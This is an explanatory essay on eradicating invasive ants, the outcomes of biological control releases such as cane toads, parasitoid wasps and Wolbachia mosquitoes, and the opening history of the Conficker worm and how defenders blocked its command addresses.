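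Killing the last ants can take years, as it did on Tiritiri Matangi, a 220-hectare island near Auckland. New Zealand's Department of Conservation had cleared the island of rats and moved threatened birds and lizards there. In March 2000 staff found Argentine ants over about ten hectares around the wharf and in a patch of less than half a hectare at the other end of the island, where a dinghy had carried them. In February 2001 a team laid fipronil paste by hand over both areas, in a grid of two metres by three. The ants in the small patch never recovered. Around the wharf their numbers fell very low, but it took 13 years to kill the last of them, and the department declared success only in 2016.

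In the original population, large numbers of ants would arrive at any new food, often within minutes. Ants from the surviving nests foraged over short distances and often walked past bait beside their own trail, even though earlier ants had eaten the same bait readily. If someone disturbed the trail, they sometimes stopped foraging altogether. The paste stayed edible for less than 12 hours, so ants that were slow to take it could easily miss it. In 2010 the team began putting the paste in small shaded vials, where it kept for five days, and no ants reappeared at the sites they treated this way.

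Ants reached the island again in 2008 and spread over half a hectare. The team cleared them in only three years with its new methods. Visitors and freight can bring the ants back at any time, so staff now search for them every year.

### How can anyone tell that the ants have gone?

In 2007 the team on Tiritiri Matangi detected no ants. In 2008 they searched the whole treated area again and found two surviving colonies. They found the next one in 2011, at a site they had searched every year since 2003. It was within five metres of where a trailer picked up all the luggage and freight from the boats. The team eventually decided to count a site as clear after three consecutive years without a detection.

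In 2014, Boser and colleagues put out 55,363 lures in areas of Santa Cruz they had treated the year before, and caught no Argentine ants. In 2015, they put out 2,250 lures, spaced more widely, in areas they had not yet searched, and found one remnant population covering about 0.3 hectares. The Conservancy has also trained dogs to tell Argentine ants from other species by smell.

Researchers on Kawau, another island near Auckland, used such searches to estimate the probability that baiting had worked. A team had baited about three hectares there in October 2012. Four surveys over the next 16 months, using hand searches, baited vials and a dog, found no ants. The researchers began with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of 25 per cent and used Bayes' theorem to revise it after each survey, ending at about 96 per cent.

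The arithmetic is simple if every search is equally good. Suppose that a search has a 55 per cent chance of finding ants that are present, and so misses them 45 per cent of the time. Starting from 25 per cent, one empty search raises the probability that the ants are gone to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45) ≈ 0.43

A second empty search raises it to 62 per cent, and a fourth to 89 per cent. But these figures hold only if each search has an independent chance of finding the ants. The nest beside the trailer is a reason to doubt that, since ants that ignore a lure one year may well ignore it the next.

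### The populations that disappeared in New Zealand

Some Argentine ant populations seem to disappear without an eradication campaign. In *The widespread collapse of an invasive species*, Cooling, Hartley and colleagues (2012) went back to 150 places in New Zealand with records of the ants and found none at 40 per cent of them. They estimated that a population survived for 14.1 years on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12.9 to 15.3). Many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two small nests, according to a summary in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, reports that Auckland sites that had lost their Argentine ants had the same communities of other ants as sites they had never reached.

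A week after the study appeared, researchers at Landcare Research, a government institute, disputed it in *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011). Darren Ward argued that nests move with the seasons, that householders and pest controllers had treated some of the sites, and that current search methods had only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding the ants.

If that detection rate applied to a single visit to each of the 150 sites, missed ants could explain all the apparent disappearances. Searchers would have found ants at only 50 to 60 per cent of the sites even if no population had died out, and Cooling's team found them at 60 per cent. Poor detection does not so easily explain why the other ants returned in Auckland or why some large populations had shrunk to a nest or two. Searchers are also likely to miss populations that small, so some of the "collapsed" populations may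 have survived. The decline looks real, but the 40 per cent figure for complete disappearance is much less certain.

Nobody has established why the populations die out. The ants in New Zealand probably descend from a single introduced nest. *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011), a university announcement of the results, suggested that the ants' low genetic diversity might make them more susceptible to disease. Another possibility is that they run out of prey. *Evolution of prudent predation* cites research in which Argentine ants ate more animal food at the edge of an advancing invasion than where they had lived for longer.

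Evidence from another species, the tawny crazy ant, has since supported disease as a cause of collapse. This ant forms supercolonies in the southern United States. *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect* (2022) reports that infection with a microsporidian, a single-celled parasite, drove populations of the ant to local extinction. The researchers then used the parasite to eliminate two large populations. Nests that exchange workers can pass on an infection as readily as food, so the lack of fighting between nests may have contributed to the collapse here too.

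*Booms, busts and population collapses in invasive ants* (Lester and Gruber, 2016) reports collapses or steep declines in nearly all the major invasive ants. These declines don't justify waiting for a population to collapse on its own, because one that lasts 14 years can displace native ants for most of that time and spread elsewhere through stowaways, and the Californian supercolony has lasted for more than a century.

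### The Mirex campaign against fire ants

The red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, reached the port of Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s and spread through the southern United States, where it stings people and livestock and builds hard mounds in fields. From 1962 the federal and state governments tried to stop it with Mirex, a slow-acting insecticide. Aircraft spread Mirex in a bait of soybean oil and ground corncobs over roughly 140 million acres (57 million hectares), counting repeat treatments. Mirex lasts for years in the environment, and it had turned up in wildlife and human tissue by the time the Environmental Protection Agency ended its use in 1978. By then the fire ant occupied far more land than when the campaign began.

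Mirex bait contained soybean oil, which attracts many kinds of ants, so it killed other ants as well as fire ants. Critics argued that each treatment helped the fire ant, the species best able to recolonize the cleared land. A fire ant queen flies off to mate and then starts a colony alone, and most such queens die, many of them killed by other ants. After a Mirex drop, few other ants were left to kill them. A single fire ant queen also produces a large colony quickly, and new queens flew in from untreated land. In Texas, Summerlin, Hung and Vinson (1977) found that fire ants returned to treated plots faster than native ants did.

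In *Experimental evidence that human impacts drive fire ant invasions and ecological change* (2008), Joshua King and Walter Tschinkel tested whether fire ants or human disturbance caused the loss of native ants. Ecologists had long known that places with many fire ants have few native ones, but that pattern alone cannot show which change causes the other. In a northern Florida forest that had no fire ants, King and Tschinkel ploughed some plots, mowed others and left the rest alone, then added fire ant colonies to some plots of each kind. Ploughing sharply reduced the native ants whether or not fire ants were present, and fire ants did well only on disturbed ground. They concluded that disturbance by people was the main cause of both the invasion and the loss of native ants. In an earlier experiment in Florida pastures, they had killed fire ant colonies with hot water, and the other ants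 did not become more common.

These results weaken the case that Mirex caused the fire ant's success, since pastures, lawns and roadsides would have suited it anyway, but they don't refute the claim that Mirex sped up its return. Tschinkel and King later found evidence that both habitat and the other ants present affect whether fire ants can establish colonies (*Ant community and habitat limit colony establishment by the fire ant*, 2017). If they are right, people will have to keep killing fire ants on land they continue to plough and mow, and shouldprefer a poison that spares other ants. The Argentine ant differs because it can also invade fairly undisturbed natural habitats.

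### Australia's fire ants

Australians found red imported fire ants at two sites in Brisbane in 2001, one in the western suburbs and one at the port, on the Fisherman Islands. A national programme began that year and removed the port population in one of the largest ant eradications on record, at roughly 8,300 hectares. The programme also removed later arrivals at Yarwun, near the port of Gladstone, and other teams eradicated the ants at Port Botany in Sydney and at Fremantle in Western Australia. The population in Brisbane's western suburbs survived and now occupies much of south-east Queensland.

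GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), an independent review by an engineering consultancy, covers the programme's history up to 2025. Governments had spent A$367 million by 2017, and then committed A$411 million to a ten-year plan to eradicate the ants by 2027. A review in 2021 found this plan insufficient. Governments then committed A$593 million for 2023 to 2027, with a new eradication target of 2032.

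The programme has done a good deal to contain the ants, but it has not yet shrunk the infestation. According to the Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews*, the 2021 review estimated that the programme had slowed the ants' spread to about 4.9 kilometres a year, compared with 48 in the United States and 80 in China. These comparisons are rough because climate, terrain and traffic differ, but the gap is large. Pianta (2026) writes in *Australia has already run the experiment of underfunding fire ant eradication* that the infested area grew from 600,000 to 850,000 hectares after governments spent around A$60 million a year instead of the A$200 million that experts had advised. Pianta works for an advocacy group that wants more funding, but the Queensland government also puts the area above 800,000 hectares, and blames inadequate funding and poor governance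 under its predecessor.

Recent progress is mixed. The Department of Agriculture (2025) reported that the programme achieved 67 per cent of its treatment targets in 2024–25, a year of difficult weather that included a cyclone. GHD rated the programme "Amber", meaning that success still appeared feasible but significant problems needed attention. One problem is that funding is uncertain after 2027, five years before the target date. GHD's terms of reference excluded the technical feasibility of eradication, so its rating reflects the programme's management more than whether fire ants can be removed from an area this large.

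A separate state effort aims to reduce fire ants where they are densest. In July 2026 the minister responsible announced that aircraft had treated more than 185,000 hectares and that fire ants had declined by 86 per cent on average on larger properties, along with a further A$10.5 million in funding (Queensland Government, *Queensland further extinguishing fire ant numbers*, 2026). The decline spares people and livestock many stings, but the remaining 14 per cent matter more for eradication because fire ant queens can fly and start new colonies elsewhere.

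New arrivals continue. The Queenslander's *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility* (2026) reports that in October 2026, after a find at a logistics centre, authorities restricted the movement of high-risk material for kilometres around. In November a New South Wales team destroyed a nest at an industrial site in Auburn, western Sydney, and then found that the infestation was wider. It included a colony with several queens, the first detected in the state. Multi-queen colonies can spread rapidly to new nests nearby, and The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026) reports that the ants may have been there for up to a year. Even so, a year-old infestation around an industrial site is far more like the port incursions that Australia has eradicated than the infestation in south-east Queensland.

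### Yellow crazy ants on Christmas Island

Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, is famous for the tens of millions of red land crabs that walk to the sea each year to breed. The crabs also clear the forest floor by eating seedlings and fallen leaves. Yellow crazy ants arrived early in the twentieth century and stayed scarce for decades. People noticed the first supercolony in 1989.

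*Invasional 'meltdown' on an oceanic island* (2003), by Dennis O'Dowd, Peter Green and Sam Lake, describes what followed. Crazy ants spray formic acid, which blinds and kills crabs. They eliminated red crabs wherever supercolonies formed, killing an estimated 10 to 15 million, perhaps a quarter to a third of the population. Without crabs, seedlings grew thickly and dead leaves rotted more slowly. In the trees, the ants tended scale insects, which suck sap and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. The ants drink the honeydew and protect the scale insects, so each population helped the other grow. Sooty mould grew on the spilt honeydew, and some large trees lost their crowns or died.

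In September 2002, helicopters dropped fipronil bait on about 2,500 hectares of supercolonies. Ant activity there fell by about 99 per cent within weeks. But the scale insects and scattered ants remained. New supercolonies formed, so managers had to bait from the air again in 2009 and 2012, and by hand in other years. The bait can also kill robber crabs, which like to eat it.

Researchers then looked for a way to cut off the honeydew that the ants fed on. In a field experiment they stopped ants from reaching the scale insects in the trees, and ant activity on the ground fell by 95 per cent in four weeks. Most of the honeydew came from one introduced species, the yellow lac scale. In its native range in Southeast Asia, a wasp about two millimetres long, *Tachardiaephagus somervillei*, lays its eggs in the scale insect, and the larvae eat it from within. The wasp was first tested on related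 insects, which had not been done before some earlier releases of natural enemies. Parks Australia then released wasps from Malaysia in December 2016.

The wasp established itself and spread. Park staff have since reported that the red crab population more than doubled, from around 50 million to well over 100 million, and they attribute much of the increase to the wasp. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the number of young crabs that return from the sea varies enormously from year to year, and a few good years could produce much of the increase without any change in the ants. The 95 per cent drop in the field experiment is better evidence that honeydew supports the supercolonies, although the experiment cut off almost all of the honeydew, which a wasp may not do.

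The wasp is meant to steer the ants back to the low numbers at which they lived on the island for decades. It doesn't have to kill any ants to do this, and nobody expects it to eradicate them. Baiting attacked the supercolonies directly but left the food supply that had built them. On the Australian mainland, managers have chosen eradication instead. 4CA's *Yellow Crazy Ant eradication milestone highlights need for continued federal funding* (2026) reports that they have declared more than 1,255 hectares around the Queensland Wet Tropics free of yellow crazy ants. An independent review judged full eradication there achievable only if funding continues.

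### Why the size of the infestation matters so much

The clearest figures on how an infestation's size affects eradication come from weeds. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002), in *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, analysed attempts by California's agriculture department to eradicate 53 infestations. Eradication usually succeeded when the infestation was smaller than one hectare. It succeeded in about a third of cases between one and 100 hectares, and in a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. They thought success was very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with a realistic budget.

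Insects show the same pattern. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin et al., 2014) covers 672 programmes against 130 species of insects and their relatives, in 91 countries, from 1890 to 2010. The size of the infested area and the ease of detecting the species influenced the outcome. Spending did not influence it, mostly because the expensive programmes had large areas to treat.

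About two thirds of attempts to eradicate ants have failed, according to *Ants evade harmful food*. Successful attempts were mostly small. In the review *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) found that only about one in ten ant eradications covered more than ten hectares. By that standard, clearing the 11 hectares on Tiritiri Matangi was a large operation.

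The 2023 assessment of invasive species by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, gives a much more encouraging figure. It reports that 88 per cent of 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands succeeded. Those attempts targeted vertebrates such as rats, goats and cats. Islands make eradication easier because the sea limits the area and slows recolonization, but goats are also easier to count than ants. The 88 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the success of ant eradication, even on islands.

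Delay makes invasive ants much more expensive to remove, because the area they occupy grows rapidly. Argentine ants in Japan spread on foot at about 125 metres a year. If they advanced evenly in all directions, they would cover about 120 hectares after five years and 1,100 after 15. At the Santa Cruz rates of $1,900 a hectare for treatment and searching, the cost would rise from around $230,000 to $2.1 million. *Undesirable dispersal* cites a consistent finding that people can easily eradicate small colonies up to about five years after an invasion, but that the task becomes extremely difficult after 15. Ants that reached a Tokyo wharf in 2010 were gone by 2015. In Nara, the ants reached a river. They seem to have spread along it 14 times as fast as on land, and insecticides there could harm aquatic animals.

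A larger population also gives a campaign more chances to fail. If each nest independently has a one per cent chance of surviving treatment, a team that treats ten nests has a 90 per cent chance of killing them all. With 100 nests the chance falls to 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. If a single surviving nest can rebuild the population, a treatment that kills 99 per cent of nests is far too unreliable for a large infestation.

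Persistence can help remove invasive ants. Mongabay's *Rangers eradicate invasive tropical fire ants in Australia's Tiwi Islands* (2026) reports that rangers and scientists took two decades to remove tropical fire ants, a relative of the red imported fire ant, from Melville Island off northern Australia. It also helps if the ants are easy to find. African big-headed ants once covered up to 55 hectares of Lord Howe Island, in the Tasman Sea. The Conversation's *How we wiped out the invasive African big-headed ant* explains that the species needs people to carry it any significant distance, so the eradication team could predict where to look.

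The Allee effect can also help eliminate a population, and managers can strengthen it by raising the threshold below which the population dies out. In the eastern United States, they scatter synthetic sex pheromone over sparse outlying populations of the spongy moth, a forest pest, so that males cannot find females. The method works best when moths are already scarce, so killing some and confusing the rest can achieve more than either would alone.

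Argentine ants have fewer weaknesses for managers to exploit, because even a surviving fragment of a nest may contain many mated queens. But small groups do seem to struggle to survive. On Tiritiri Matangi, several small nests disappeared in seasons when nobody had laid poison there. Other ants may have displaced them, since some species compete well with Argentine ants when the numbers are more even. If so, a poison that spares those competitors would make the last nests less likely to recover. Scent trails may be another weak point, because small groups struggle to maintain them. David Suckling and colleagues (2008) spread synthetic trail scent on the ground in Hawaii and found that Argentine ants could no longer follow their trails properly.

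The weakness of the last surviving nests makes them hard to poison. A nest with few foragers and faint trails gathers less food and probably competes less well, but it also finds bait more slowly, sends fewer ants to collect it and has fewer neighbours to share it with.

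## Organisms released on purpose: cane toads, parasitic wasps and Wolbachia

Argentine ants, fire ants and yellow crazy ants all spread well and do serious damage, but biologists study them partly because of the damage. A species that spreads just as fast and harms nothing attracts little research. To learn whether success at spreading predicts harm, researchers have to compare many introduced species, including the harmless ones.

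Ricciardi and Cohen made such a comparison in *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007). They collected published rates of spread, in kilometres a year, for 67 introduced species: 33 invertebrates, 14 vertebrates, 14 plants and six large seaweeds. They then scored each species from 0 to 7 for the harm it had done to native species. A species scored 0 if nobody had shown any harm, 3 if it had caused a significant decline in one native species at one site, and 7 if it had cut the populations of at least two native species by more than 80 per cent in several regions. The correlation between harm and rate of spread was −0.04 for the average rate and 0.02 for the maximum rate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that faster spreaders always do more harm.

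They also checked whether species that establish themselves easily do more harm. For mammals, fishes, amphibians and reptiles with at least five documented introductions, they calculated the share of introductions that had succeeded. The correlation between this share and harm was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Goldfish, for example, have spread around the world without substantial ecological damage, and an Asian clam has had strong effects in San Francisco Bay despite hardly spreading.

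A sample of 67 species is large enough to rule out a strong relationship, but a weak one, with a correlation of about 0.2, would still fit the data. The ranking also records the worst damage found anywhere, so it mostly measures how severe a species' effects can be, not its total harm. A species that covers a continent does damage in more places, even if the damage in each is mild. Ricciardi and Cohen could not match a species' spread with its harm in the same region, and they left out damage to soils, food webs and local economies. Many species had no usable data. Ricciardi and others later pointed out that nobody has studied the impact of the vast majority of invasions.

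Later studies partly agree. Kiswaga, Mbwambo and colleagues (2020), in *More widespread alien tree species do not have larger impacts on regeneration*, measured spread and harm in the same place, a botanical garden in Tanzania. They tested up to 29 introduced plants and found no link between how far a species had spread and its effect on the seeds and seedlings of native trees. But *Are High-Impact Species Predictable?* (2013), a study of introduced grasses in northern Australia, found two general predictors of serious impact, rate of spread and habitat. This study counted harm to farming as well as to the environment, which may explain some of the difference. It also points out that nobody can measure a plant's rate of spread until the plant is already widespread, so the rate is of little use for screening new plants.

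A species' spread is therefore a poor predictor of how badly it will affect the places it reaches. Biological control, the release of one organism to suppress another, helps show why. People who release such an organism, called an agent, usually want it to establish itself and spread. Cane toads in Australia, a parasitic wasp in Africa and bacteria-carrying mosquitoes in Indonesia all did so, with very different results.

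### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935 officials released cane toads in northeastern Australia to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The founding group was 101 toads from Hawaii, according to *Skin resistance to water gain and loss has changed in cane toads*. Their ancestors had come from French Guiana by way of Puerto Rico, where people had also used them against sugar-cane pests.

The toads failed to control the beetles but spread throughout tropical Australia. A female can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time, and the invasion has advanced by as much as 55 kilometres a year, according to *Differences in morphology and in composition and release of parotoid gland secretion*. The toads do most of their harm by poisoning the animals that eat them. Glands on a toad's shoulders release a poison that acts on the heart. Australia has no native toads, so most of its predators have no evolutionary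 history with this poison, and they die within minutes, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024).

The effects differ greatly even between closely related predators. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, counted two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites, some of which toads had occupied for up to 80 years. *Varanus panoptes* collapsed when toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, while *Varanus varius* was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more alternative food. Some populations of freshwater crocodiles have declined sharply and others have hardly changed, according to *Taking the bait*.

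People can reduce the damage locally. Cane toad tadpoles find and eat newly laid toad eggs by following traces of the toad's poison in the water. In *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, Crossland, Haramura and colleagues (2012) baited funnel traps with the poison and removed nearly all the toad tadpoles from natural ponds. The traps caught few native animals because the poison repels most of them. Other researchers train wild crocodiles to avoid toads, relying on animals' tendency to reject a food that has made them ill. Both methods have to be repeated pond by pond or river by river, and neither can remove toads from the continent.

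### A wasp against the cassava mealybug

Cassava is a starchy root and a staple food in much of Africa. The cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking insect from the Paraguay river basin, reached the continent and cut yields by roughly 80 per cent in some regions. *Modelling cassava production and pest management under biotic and abiotic constraints* reports that scientists released the wasp *Anagyrus lopezi* in Africa in 1981 and that it suppressed the mealybug permanently. Like the wasp on Christmas Island, *A. lopezi* lays its eggs inside the pest.

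The mealybug invaded Southeast Asia in 2008, and scientists released the same wasp in Thailand soon afterwards. *Continental-scale suppression of an invasive pest by a host-specific parasitoid* combined regional insect surveys, multi-year population studies and field experiments. The wasp kept mealybugs below damaging numbers over a wide area, and yields recovered by up to ten tonnes a hectare. This pest control is worth several hundred dollars a hectare, by the study's estimate.

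The wasp may also have saved forest. *Biological control of an agricultural pest protects tropical forests* reports that Thai cassava yields fell by 18 per cent over 2009 and 2010 and that prices rose. Farmers in neighbouring countries responded by expanding their cassava area from 713,000 hectares in 2009 to more than a million by 2011, and peak deforestation rates rose by 185 to 608 per cent, depending on the country. After the wasp's release, mealybug outbreaks declined, the cassava area shrank and deforestation slowed by 31 to 95 per cent. The effect on yields is better established than the effect on forests, because many other things influence crop prices and how much land farmers clear.

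The wasp's narrow diet keeps it from attacking many other insects and ties its numbers to those of the pest. When mealybugs become scarce, fewer wasps find a place to lay their eggs, so the wasps become scarce too. If the mealybugs return, the wasps can increase again without anyone intervening. Cane toads can live on many other kinds of prey, so a shortage of beetles does not reduce their numbers in the same way.

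### Mosquitoes that carry Wolbachia

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects. It does not occur naturally in *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that transmits dengue, so scientists injected it into mosquito embryos. Infected mosquitoes are much less able to transmit dengue and several other viruses. Infected females pass the bacterium to their offspring. *Toward an Integrated Response to Arboviral Threats in the Americas* (2026) explains that these females can breed with any male, whereas uninfected females generally produce no living offspring if they mate with an infected male.

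The more common the bacterium is, the more uninfected females lose their eggs. A simple model shows how this creates a threshold. Let p be the share of mosquitoes that carry the bacterium, and suppose that carrying it reduces a female's offspring by a fraction s. Relative to a healthy female with an uninfected mate, an infected female then has 1 − s times as many offspring. An uninfected female meets an infected male with probability p and loses all her eggs when she does, so on average she has 1 − p times as many. The share in the next generation is

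p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)²]

The bacterium becomes more common only if its share of the population, p, is greater than s. If s is 0.2, a share of 50 per cent grows to 62 per cent after one generation and 99 per cent after four, while a share of 10 per cent falls to 9 per cent after one generation. The threshold resembles a strong Allee effect. A release programme has to raise the bacterium's share above it, after which the bacterium can spread without help.

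The strongest early evidence that this reduces dengue comes from Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Utarini, Indriani and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*, divided 26 square kilometres of the city, with about 312,000 residents, into 24 areas and chose 12 at random for releases. Between March and December 2017 they put out infected mosquito eggs in nine to 14 rounds. The bacterium established itself in all 12 areas. Over the next 27 months, typically about 96 per cent of the *Aedes aegypti* there carried it.

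The team then tested people aged three to 45 who came to local clinics with a fever. They compared those who had dengue with those whose fever had another cause, so that differences in how readily people see a doctor would not distort the result. The tests found dengue in 67 of 2,905 participants from the treated areas (2.3 per cent) and in 318 of 3,401 from the untreated areas (9.4 per cent). The estimated efficacy was 77.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 65.3 to 84.9). Thirteen participants from treated areas went to hospital with dengue, compared with 102 from untreated areas.

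The trial had no placebo and stopped slightly early because of Covid-19, but with random assignment and a difference this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the second year the researchers also found the bacterium at the edges of some untreated areas, so they had not fully contained it even within a trial.

In the newest trial, which ran in the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte from 2020 to 2024, researchers regularly tested the blood of almost 6,000 schoolchildren, with or without symptoms, to detect infections as well as illness. Matthew Davis (2026) reports in *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* that 4 per cent of tests were positive in neighbourhoods with *Wolbachia* mosquitoes and 14 per cent elsewhere. The releases were 68.5 per cent effective against dengue and 73.3 per cent effective against chikungunya, another virus that the mosquito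 carries. All the neighbourhoods received the same pesticides and other mosquito control, according to ABC News' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off* (2026), and the protection held through the severe epidemic of 2024.

Two other Brazilian cities, separated by a bay, show how much the durability of a release can vary. In Niterói, releases covered three quarters of the urban population between 2017 and 2019 and the rest by 2023. Anders, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases*, found the bacterium in at least 95 per cent of mosquitoes in every neighbourhood they checked four years after the first phase, without any further releases there. Reported dengue was 89 per cent lower than in the ten years before the programme. Dengue varies greatly from year to year,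 which limits this before-and-after comparison, but in 2024 Niterói also had fewer cases than the surrounding state, at 374 per 100,000 people compared with 1,884.

In Rio de Janeiro, the same programme released 67 million mosquitoes over part of the city, but on average only 32 per cent of the mosquitoes there came to carry the bacterium. In 2022 health teams switched to a new larvicide, an insecticide that kills mosquito larvae, and the mosquito population crashed. Padilha, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Wolbachia introgression in Rio de Janeiro remains at sub-optimal levels*, report that uninfected mosquitoes recovered within weeks but infected ones did not, probably because the bacterium makes mosquito eggs less likely to survive. Thirty months later, only about 10 per cent of mosquitoes carried it across the 12 neighbourhoods they sampled. They doubt that the bacterium can recover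 without new releases, because its advantage depends on being common.

### How biologists test an agent before release

An agent's host range is the set of species it can attack. Before releasing an agent, biologists test its host range by offering it other species, especially relatives of the target. In a no-choice test, they confine the agent with a single non-target species and see whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces healthy young. In a choice test, they offer the target as well and see which species the agent prefers. *Host-Plant Selection Behavior of Ophraella communa* also lists cage tests and open-field tests, in which insects have more room to behave as they would in the wild.

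Stutz, De Clerck-Floate and colleagues (2021), in *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana*, tested a European moth whose larvae eat the roots of oxeye daisy, a weed in North America and Australia. When the moth had no choice of plant, it developed on 11 of the 74 species tested. It might attack fewer in the wild, because a confined insect often accepts a plant it would otherwise pass over. Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non target impacts* treats it as a general rule that biocontrol agents attack far fewer plants in the field than in the laboratory. An exception can occur when the population booms after a release, because crowded insects may spill over onto plants that could not support them for long.

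When the tests have been wrong, they have mostly overestimated the risk. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues compared test results with later field records for five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States. The tests had generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it. They also concluded that regulators would probably reject all five insects today. Rejecting a safe agent also does harm, because the weed keeps spreading.

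Agents released against weeds have rarely done serious harm to other plants. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 agents released up to May 2012. Of these, 43 had attacked at least one other plant, but only four, or 0.8 per cent of the total, had reduced another plant's population. An earlier count that they cite found that six agents, or 1.5 per cent of those released by then, had attacked plants that nobody expected them to.

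The true rates may be higher. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* (2024) cites a review arguing that some attacks go undetected or unreported. The figures also cover only weed control. According to *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, host-range testing began later for agents that attack insects than for those that attack weeds, after field evidence that some had harmed native species. The mealybug wasp dates from 1981, so its good record probably owes more to its narrow diet than to the kind of test regulators now expect. Hajek (2016) reviewed agents released against insects and rejected many claims of serious environmental harm, but still called for more monitoring after release.

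Suckling and Sforza judged the worst cases to be predictable. In one, Americans released a European weevil in 1969 to control introduced thistles. Tests had shown that the weevil was safe for crops, but officials at the time gave little weight to native thistles, which people later came to value more. The weevil went on to damage some of these native thistles.

A test of the cane toad's diet would also have missed its worst effect, which is on its predators. A modern assessment would still count the toad's broad diet heavily against it.

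Safety tests also don't show that an agent will work. According to a summary by EPPO, the plant protection organization for Europe and the Mediterranean, about 66 per cent of the weeds targeted by 2012 came under at least some control. Practitioners therefore also try to select for effect. Under the international code reproduced in iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*, they should choose agents with the potential to control the target and release only those that are safe and approved. The mealybug wasp is no more benevolent than the cane toad. It kills mealybugs because its larvae need food, and people chose it because they wanted the mealybugs killed.

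### Why a release is hard to take back

Suckling and Sforza observe that the main benefit and the risk of biological control both arise because the agents reproduce and disperse by themselves. This is why African farmers do not have to buy new wasps each season, and also why Australians cannot get rid of their toads. In the 1950s, people released a South American moth on Caribbean islands to control native cacti that they regarded as weeds. The moth later reached Florida, where nobody had approved its introduction, and the people who had released it could not recall it. It may drive a rare native cactus there to extinction.

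A useful organism can also persist after its benefit has faded. Maurício Lacerda Nogueira, one of the Belo Horizonte researchers, expects the dengue virus to evolve resistance to *Wolbachia* "at some point", although he thinks the way the bacterium blocks the virus could make this harder. The mosquitoes would still carry the bacterium, because its spread depends on which matings succeed, not on whether it protects people.

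In Rio, however, a change of larvicide largely undid a Wolbachia release that its sponsors had hoped would last. Nobody had planned this, and the bacterium was vulnerable because it had never become common enough there and harmed the mosquito's eggs. Its failure in Rio gives no reason to think that people could deliberately remove it from Niterói, let alone remove toads from Australia. Monitoring cannot remove a released organism either, though in Rio it did show that the bacterium had declined and that neighbourhoods needed new releases.

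Singapore uses a method it can stop. It releases only male mosquitoes, which do not bite, and these carry *Wolbachia*. Wild females that mate with them lay eggs that don't hatch, so the mosquito population shrinks. The bacterium does not pass to the next generation because only females transmit it. Workers also irradiate the mosquitoes to sterilize any females released by mistake. Chang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence*, randomly assigned eight areas to releases and seven to none. The two groups had almost the same dengue rates beforehand. During the trial, the treated areas averaged 11.31 reported cases a month per 100,000 residents, compared with 36.57 in the others.

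This required releasing between one and six males per resident, twice a week, for two years. If the releases end, wild mosquitoes can return and bring dengue back. Singapore plans to invest $500 million in controlling dengue with *Wolbachia* mosquitoes, but Albert Ko, another leader of the Belo Horizonte trial, told Davis that "the world is not Singapore." A city that cannot afford to release mosquitoes every week may reasonably prefer the kind that spread by themselves, even though it would have no reliable way to remove them.

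## The Conficker worm: a program that kept spreading without an operator

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network. Many worms also link the infected machines into a botnet, a group of computers that an operator can command remotely, for instance to send spam. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Its operators lost control of most of it within months, but researchers kept counting the infected machines for years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) could therefore study how such a population declines when hardly anyone is controlling it.

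Conficker entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the worm appeared, but about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm, gives estimates of five to 15 million infected machines. Some belonged to the British, French and German armed forces.

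### How the operators lost control

Each day, every machine infected with an early version of Conficker worked out the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators could send new instructions by registering one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250 every day to stop them.

Researchers soon learned to predict the lists. In early 2009 Microsoft, security firms, academics and the companies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the operators could use them. Many of the infected machines' calls then went to the defenders' servers, which recorded each call and sent no instructions back.

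This kind of blocking works only while someone keeps it up. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had tried the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye held the addresses for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

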